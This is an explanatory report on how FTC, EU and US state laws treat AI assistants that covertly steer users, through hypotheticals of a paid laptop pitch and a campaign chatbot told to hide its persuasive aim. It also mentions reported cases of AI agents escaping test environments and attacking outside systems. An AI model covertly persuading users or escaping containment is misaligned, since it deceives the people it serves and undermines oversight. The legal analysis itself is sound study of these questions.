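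The post is probably no longer on the FTC's website. Common Dreams' *Trump FTC Deletes Lina Khan-Era Blog Posts Warning of Threat AI Poses* reports that the agency removed posts about AI from Khan's time as chair, though it does not list Atleson's among them. New York University has republished the full text. The removal has little legal effect, since the staff post was never binding and the deception statement remains in force. The law firm Reed Smith notes that in July 2026 the FTC itself proposed a policy statement that applies the same test to AI companies.

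### Applying the test to an assistant

Suppose Norvane's maker pays the company behind a general-purpose assistant, and the assistant gives the student the Norvane pitch in its own voice, with no label. The assistant never claims in its answer that the advice is independent. But she asked for advice, and the answer has the same form as the assistant's unpaid ones, so the net impression is that the assistant weighed up the laptops for her.

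For now, the reasoning of the 2002 letter favours the student, because most assistants' answers have not been for sale. The company could reply that everyone knows AI firms need revenue, which might become a good defence if paid recommendations grew so common that people expected them. The student doesn't need to be in the majority, provided a significant minority would make the same mistake. If the company used the system prompt to tell the model to hide the payment, it would find it very hard to argue that her reading was unreasonable, since it had intended that reading.

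The company could more plausibly argue that the payment is not material. In the bookshop experiment, the warning and label did not clearly reduce the choice of sponsored books. The FTC's 2002 letter cites a Consumers Union survey in which 56% of people said that a clear notice of paid rankings would make no difference to whether they used a search engine, but 30% said it would make them less likely to use it. The bookshop label may also have failed because people did not understand what it implied, rather than because the information was unimportant to them. In any case, the FTC presumes that a false appearance of independence is material, and the company would have to rebut that.

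A disclosure could prevent the deception, but only if the student sees it in time. A sentence in the terms of service would fail, and a link under the answer that opens an explanation would resemble Warner Bros.' "Show More" button. The encyclopedia and infomercial orders suggest a notice before the recommendation begins and another beside any button that lets her buy. The FTC's 1967 warning implies that a label may not correct the impression if the paid passage has the same voice, typeface and position as honest advice. The company would then have to move the advertisement out of the answer.

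Even if the company disclosed the payment, the pitch itself could still be deceptive. The assistant has no general duty to mention the Calder. But it wrote that cheaper laptops exist and that many "need charging by the afternoon", which a reasonable student could take to mean that she can't get a full day's use for less money. The Calder runs for about 10 hours and costs $150 less, so that implied claim may well be misleading. The FTC would still find it harder to prove deception from slanted emphasis like this than from a hidden payment.

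Whether a shop's AI assistant needs a disclosure depends on how the shop presents it. The Endorsement Guides do not require anyone to disclose a connection that the audience already expects, and people on a shop's website expect the shop to try to sell them something. A "shop assistant" that recommends the shop's stock may therefore need no notice. If the shop calls it an "independent laptop expert", the case is closer to that of CSGO Lotto's owners, who posed as ordinary players.

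The FTC judges a targeted advertisement by its effect on reasonable members of the group it targets. An AI assistant can write a different pitch for every user, so the relevant group might be as small as one person. Nobody has yet explained how to decide what a reasonable member of that group would think.

### Where the FTC's approach falls short

The FTC mostly proceeds case by case, and each order binds only the parties named in it. Other companies can learn from the published facts, but one that ignores them risks little more than an order to stop. The FTC is also cautious about bringing cases over cheap products that people buy often and can easily judge, because it reasons that sellers who want repeat customers have little reason to lie. An assistant that nudged people towards one brand of coffee would probably be a low priority, even if it did so millions of times a day.

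Disguised persuasion is likely to be harder to detect with assistants. Anyone could watch the Warner Bros. videos and click "Show More". With an assistant, the evidence is in a private chat, a system prompt or a contract. The FTC can demand such records once it opens an investigation, but it first needs a reason to open one, such as a leak, a complaint or an outside audit.

There is also little evidence that the disclosures the FTC orders work. The four settlements require companies to make disclosures and, in several cases, to check that influencers have posted them, but the announced terms don't require any company to test whether viewers understand them. The 2002 letter acknowledged that there were very few studies, and the "Blurred Lines" report is a rare case of the agency commissioning its own. The FTC's standard is whether people recognise an advertisement as advertising. In Amazeen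 and Wojdynski's study, few readers did so even when the label began "paid advertisement from", which is almost the wording that the FTC had required on infomercials for decades. A company could therefore use the recommended wording and still fall far short of the FTC's standard.

Enforcement also depends on who runs the agency. In 2024 the FTC obtained an order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate customer reviews. In December 2025, under new leadership, the agency set the order aside, saying the case unduly burdened AI innovation (Ensor and Feldman, 2026, *What Businesses Offering AI Should Expect From The FTC*).

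The FTC's policy on disguised formats covers only commercial speech. It applies to a company that hides a payment for a laptop recommendation, but generally not to a campaign that instructs a chatbot to change voters' minds about housing policy and conceal that it is doing so.

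## What the law requires of assistants in 2026

In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy that would cover some political slant in AI answers if the company selling the assistant had put it there. To avoid liability, the company would have to give users something close to an intent disclosure. Laws already in force in Europe and several US states mostly require less. A company usually complies by telling people that they are talking to an AI, or who paid for an advertisement.

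### The FTC's proposal on hidden steering

The FTC's proposed statement concerns what the agency calls the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. The law firm Arnold & Porter summarizes the argument in *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026). The FTC believes AI companies have promised, openly or by implication, that their systems will pursue users' goals as faithfully and accurately as technology and resources allow. Consumers therefore have reason to expect this. A company that steers answers towards a goal users neither requested nor expect may be deceiving them, under the same test the FTC applies to disguised advertising.

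The FTC's main example is a developer that secretly trains a model to correct "historical injustices" when it answers factual questions. Spencer Fane's *FTC proposes new policy on AI accuracy* lists two more examples, building in "equity" goals and avoiding politically sensitive topics without telling users. To show how much people rely on the answers, the FTC says that over 90% of users don't fact-check them further. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* traces that figure to a *Forbes* column about research by Anthropic.

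The FTC does not treat mistakes caused by the limits of the technology as deceptive in themselves, though a company could still mislead people about how often they happen. The FTC also accepts that AI systems pursue several goals at once and that users often expect this. Sayyed (2026) notes in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* that one footnote in the proposed statement exempts limits imposed for cybersecurity and refusals to produce content that the First Amendment does not protect. Sayyed ran the FTC's policy planning office from 2018 to 2021 and was writing in a personal capacity.

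A company can avoid deceiving users by telling them what goal its assistant is pursuing. Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) reprints the FTC's summary, under which the company must make clear that it is "prioritizing objectives different than those consumers requested or would otherwise expect". This is effectively an intent disclosure. According to Reed Smith, companies would have to give it clearly and repeatedly. A sentence in the terms of service would probably not be enough, and a single notice that later marketing obscures might not be either. The FTC supplies no model wording, and Arnold & Porter asks whether it would be enough to say that a system's answers comply with anti-discrimination law.

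The proposal could also affect operators. Arnold & Porter warn that any company that adapts another firm's model for its own customers may be at risk, even if it has little control over how the underlying model behaves.

### The executive order and Colorado's law

In December 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14365 directed the FTC to explain how the FTC Act overrides state laws that "require alterations of the truthful outputs of AI models". The order singled out Colorado's AI Act. The FTC says the original act required AI companies to avoid outputs with a disparate impact, meaning outputs that disadvantage one group even if nobody intended it. Colorado has since revised the act, but the FTC argues that AI companies could still be liable when customers use their products in discriminatory ways. If a developer altered its model's answers to reduce that risk and didn't tell users, it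 could be deceiving them, and obeying a state law would be no defence.

The FTC concludes that federal law displaces any state law that requires a company to deceive its customers. This is the weakest part of the proposal because, if disclosure prevents deception, as the FTC accepts, a company can follow Colorado's law and tell its users that it is doing so. Sayyed makes this argument, and *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026), a joint submission by those two digital rights groups and EFF, adds that the FTC has not identified any state law that requires deception. Arnold & Porter suggest a possible reply, that state laws could still obstruct federal law by pushing developers into changes that are difficult to disclose fully. But that seems to be a reason for the FTC to explain what counts as adequate disclosure, not to set the state law aside.

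In *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, the National Consumer Law Center accuses the FTC of falsely claiming that any attempt to correct bias makes a system less accurate. If a hiring model underrates qualified women, for example, correcting that bias makes its ratings more accurate.

The FTC (2026) announced that its commissioners had voted 2–0 to seek comments on its proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). It accepted comments until 31 July, and at the end of August the Federal Register still listed the statement as a proposal. Even a final version would not bind the courts.

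### Should the government judge accuracy?

The three digital rights groups want the FTC to withdraw the proposal. They compare it to a policy that would require a newspaper claiming to report the truth to change its editing or print a prominent notice about its ideology. The free-market R Street Institute agrees with the FTC that conflicting state AI laws are a burden. But its *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026) also objects to federal "algorithmic speech-policing".

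Keith Fentonmiller, in Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026), recalls that the FTC declined in 2004 to challenge Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced". The agency's chairman said that evaluating news content was a task for the American people, not a government agency. Fentonmiller also asks what would happen to Truthly, a chatbot that openly offers a Catholic view but also advertises that it "tells you the truth". If customers struggled to reconcile the two messages, Truthly's honest disclosure could fail the FTC's standard.

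Arnold & Porter expects the FTC to reply that it would be policing misleading commercial statements, which the First Amendment does not protect. That reply works in some cases. For example, if a company advertises that its assistant has no political instructions but the system prompt contains one, the FTC can compare the advertisement with the prompt without deciding who is right about politics. Sayyed would limit the policy to claims of this kind, such as a claim that a system consulted certain sources. Investigators could also apply the counterfactual test by removing the hidden instruction.

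But the test requires a version of the model without the goal for comparison. The digital rights groups point out that no neutral version exists, because developers make choices about values throughout training. Their objection seems right where a slant comes from training as a whole. The FTC would then probably have to decide what an accurate answer looks like.

Critics also say the FTC lacks evidence. The digital rights groups note that it cites no survey or complaint data about what people expect from AI, and Fentonmiller says the agency does not identify one deceived consumer. Sayyed adds that the claim that companies secretly train models to distort facts rests on a single news report about an employee's remarks. The 90% figure shows that people rely on the answers, but they might still expect the system to balance accuracy against safety or tone.

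The FTC can bring a case even if no customer has been deceived. But under its own 1983 statement, it should have evidence of how consumers understand a promise that is only implied and isn't obvious from the advertisement. The slogans the FTC quotes include "Meet your thinking partner", which few people would take as a promise about training. It is also hard to find one promise made by the whole industry, since xAI has called Grok "truth-seeking" while Anthropic has described Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure". Surveys could show what users of each product expect. The FTC can also order companies to supply information, as it did in September 2025, when it asked seven companies about their companion chatbots, including how they use disclosures and advertising to inform users.

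Another complaint is that the examples all point in one political direction. Sayyed observes that an undisclosed safety refusal also steers a user away from her goal. If the FTC wants to exempt such refusals but punish the "equity" goal, it needs evidence that users expect the refusals and not the goal. The digital rights groups warn that a later Commission could use the same power against answers about vaccines or climate science. A neutrally worded policy would answer Sayyed's complaint but not theirs, because they object to any federal standard of accuracy.

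The required notice may be unconstitutional. US courts generally let the government make businesses disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what they sell, and a notice in which a company admits putting ideology above accuracy is neither factual in that sense nor uncontroversial. The digital rights groups suggest that a law requiring companies to publish their system prompts might survive a challenge, because the text already exists and companies would not have to characterise their own values. They cite a 2026 study by Anna Neumann and colleagues in which 89% of participants supported at least some transparency about system prompts.

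Few students would read several pages of instructions before buying a laptop, so such a law would probably benefit auditors and journalists most.

### Whether the reasoning covers paid recommendations

The FTC wrote about ideology, but its reasoning applies at least as well to money, because a company's motive does not affect whether it has deceived someone. Sayyed argues that if undisclosed steering is deceptive, the principle must cover every kind that consumers do not expect. An assistant that recommends the Norvane because its maker paid is pursuing a goal that the student did not request and has no reason to expect.

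Most of the objections are also weaker here. The FTC can require a company to disclose a payment without deciding which laptop is better or what the company believes. But the proposal adds little, since the FTC's older policies already cover hidden payments. It could add more where no money changes hands. For example, an AI company might train its assistant to favour the company's other products or to prolong conversations, and neither practice fits easily into rules about paid endorsements.

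The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute, supports the proposal and would extend it to an assistant's sources. In *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), FDD asks the FTC to require a notice when an answer relies heavily on media controlled by a hostile government. It compares this to the duty to disclose a hidden tie behind an endorsement. The comparison is imperfect, because an influencer knows who paid her, while an AI company may not know who shaped the web pages its model was trained on. A company could more easily label a state-run site that the assistant looked up during the conversation.

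### Current investigations

Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts wrote to OpenAI and other AI companies in January 2026 to ask about advertising in chatbots. A single senator cannot force a company to answer, so his letters mattered mainly as public pressure.

State attorneys general have more power. A coalition from dozens of states is investigating OpenAI, according to HNGN's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General Over ChatGPT Ads* (2026). On 12 June, New York's attorney general subpoenaed the company for records on its advertising, its methods of keeping users engaged, consumer and health data, protections for minors and older users, its models and its internal policies. OpenAI said it was cooperating. This seems the most likely of the open inquiries to uncover a hidden commercial influence on answers, because internal records could show whether advertising staff have any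 say in how the model behaves. But the states have asked about many subjects, and a request for advertising records does not mean they suspect disguised ads.

The FTC's own investigation is wider still. On 30 September the agency confirmed that it has been investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies since the summer over risks to consumers, CBS News reported in *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). A day earlier, technology leaders had signed a voluntary AI accord at the White House, according to Ruberry's *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (2026). Officials spoke of possible unfair or deceptive acts, but Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), a summary of the first press reports, found no description of the specific conduct under examination.

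The FTC then sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents on 14 October, as Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. Curi's source said each demand was more than 50 pages long, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). The FTC asked about security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, and planned to make senior executives testify.

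The investigation therefore appears to be mainly about safety. It follows reports by both companies that their AI agents had escaped test environments and attacked outside systems. The marketing materials could still be relevant to disguised persuasion, because the July proposal depends on what companies have promised about their assistants. Nothing reported so far suggests that the FTC is looking for paid or political steering.

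### The European rules

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. A company that provides an AI system meant to interact with people must make sure those people know they are dealing with an AI, at the latest when the interaction begins. No notice is necessary if this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. A shop that builds an assistant on somebody else's model and offers it under its own name would normally be the provider. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving existing systems more time to meet a separate duty to mark AI-generated content in machine-readable form, but it did not propose delaying the notice for chatbots.

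Article 50 does not require the provider to reveal what the AI is trying to do. Since February 2025, Article 5 of the same act has banned AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in a way that causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. A student who pays $150 more for a good laptop has probably not suffered significant harm. A chatbot that talks someone into a ruinous loan by inventing facts might well be illegal, and disclosing its aim would not make it legal.

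The closest thing to a binding requirement to disclose intent is the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. Under the directive, a business misleads consumers by omission if it doesn't identify the commercial intent of what it is doing, that intent isn't already apparent from the context, and the omission is likely to change a consumer's decision. The directive does not mention AI, but it applies to any commercial practice. As under the FTC's test, a shop that called its assistant an "independent laptop expert" would risk breaking this rule. Calling it a "sales assistant" would probably be enough, even though the student wouldn't learn from that name that the assistant had instructions to sell one particular laptop.

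An amendment also prohibits businesses from providing search results that contain paid advertisements or paid rankings without clearly disclosing them. It applies to results given "in response to a consumer's online search query", and it is unclear whether a recommendation in a chat counts. Either way, the general duty to reveal commercial intent should cover a hidden payment.

Political persuasion has its own law, Regulation 2024/900, which has applied in full since October 2025. It covers messages from political actors and messages designed to influence an election, a referendum or the making of a law. Each advertisement must carry a label stating that it is political, who sponsored it, which vote or law it concerns and whether the sponsor targeted it at particular people. A longer notice gives details such as the amount spent. Campaigns may use personal data to target online advertisements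 only if people have given the data themselves and explicitly consented, and they may not build profiles from sensitive data such as political opinions.

These rules suit an advertisement that somebody writes once and shows to many people. A chatbot writes a new message for each voter and may learn her political opinions from the conversation. Regulators will have to decide whether adapting an argument to what the voter has just said counts as targeting.

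### State laws in the United States

California's bot law, in force since 2019, is the best-known state law on bots used to sell or campaign. It prohibits using a bot to mislead people in California about its artificial identity in order to deceive them about the content of a message and so encourage a purchase or influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses that the bot is a bot is not liable under the law, which does not require them to disclose that it is being used to sell or to win votes.

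In commerce, Maine's 2025 law similarly bars businesses from using a chatbot in a way that could make a reasonable consumer think it is human, unless they clearly say it is not. Utah generally requires a business to disclose that it is using generative AI only when the customer clearly asks, but members of regulated professions must disclose it in high-risk conversations without being asked.

Utah has a stricter law for chatbots that offer mental health support. The company behind one may not advertise a specific product in the conversation unless the chatbot labels the advertisement and discloses any sponsorship or business tie behind it. Few other laws require sponsorship disclosure in the conversation itself, where the persuasion takes place. A similar rule for shopping assistants would cover the Norvane pitch if Norvane's maker had paid for it.

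| Law | Disclosure required | From whom | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Identity | Providers of chatbots | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (lower for small firms) |
| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Commercial intent; sponsorship in search results | Businesses dealing with consumers | Set by each country; at least 4% of turnover in coordinated cross-border cases |
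| EU Regulation 2024/900 | Sponsorship, the vote or law concerned, and any targeting | Publishers of political advertising, with information from sponsors | 6% of annual income, budget or turnover |
| FTC Act, Section 5 | Sponsorship and other material connections | Sellers and endorsers | Usually no fine for a first violation |
| FTC proposal of July 2026 | Intent, if users would not expect the goal | Companies that market AI systems | None of its own |
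| California bot law | Identity | Anyone using a bot deceptively to sell or win votes | $2,500 per violation, under the state's unfair competition law |
| Maine chatbot law | Identity | Businesses | $10,000 per intentional violation |
| Utah generative AI law | Identity, mostly on request | Businesses and regulated professionals | $2,500 per violation |
| Utah mental health chatbot law | Identity and sponsorship | Suppliers of these chatbots | $2,500 per violation |

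None of these laws requires an assistant to disclose its persuasive tactics. The fines per violation look small, but if each conversation counted as a separate violation, 10,000 conversations in California without the required disclosure could lead to fines of up to $25 million.

### A campaign that admits its chatbot is an AI

Suppose a group campaigning for rent control puts a chatbot on its website under the heading "Ask our AI about housing". In the system prompt, the group tells the chatbot to win each visitor's support for a rent control bill, to rely on facts and evidence, and not to reveal that it is trying to persuade. A visitor asks whether rent control reduces housing supply. The chatbot gives her eight accurate facts, all favouring the bill.

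The group has complied with California's bot law because the heading identifies the chatbot as an AI. The FTC Act generally does not apply, since the group is not selling anything, and the July proposal concerns companies that market AI systems. If the group were a federal political committee, election rules would require its website to state who paid for it, but a group that campaigns only on housing policy may not have to disclose this.

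In the EU, the heading would also satisfy Article 50. The law on unfair commercial practices wouldn't apply, and accurate facts about housing are unlikely to count as a manipulative technique that causes significant harm. The regulation on political advertising probably would apply, because the group designed the chatbot to influence legislation. If so, the visitor should see a label that identifies the conversation as political advertising and names the group and the bill. She could then work out that the chatbot favors one side. But the label would not have to mention that the chatbot was instructed to change her mind or to hide its attempt to do so.

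This omission matters because, in the UK experiment on campaign chatbots, an AI label did not change how persuasive the chatbot was, while a notice that also revealed its aim and instructions cut persuasion by about half. A US campaign can therefore comply with an identity law and probably keep nearly all of its chatbot's influence. The European label discloses more than the first notice but less than the second, and its effect on a conversation is unknown.

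A US law requiring the missing notice would face a stronger constitutional challenge than a law about laptops, because courts protect political speech more than commercial speech. It might still survive, since the Supreme Court in *Citizens United* (2010) struck down limits on political spending by corporations but upheld a requirement that election advertisements name their sponsors. A notice such as "This chatbot has instructions to win your support for the rent control bill" would state a fact that the group created when it wrote the system prompt. A law that made the group describe its argument as biased would be much harder to defend.
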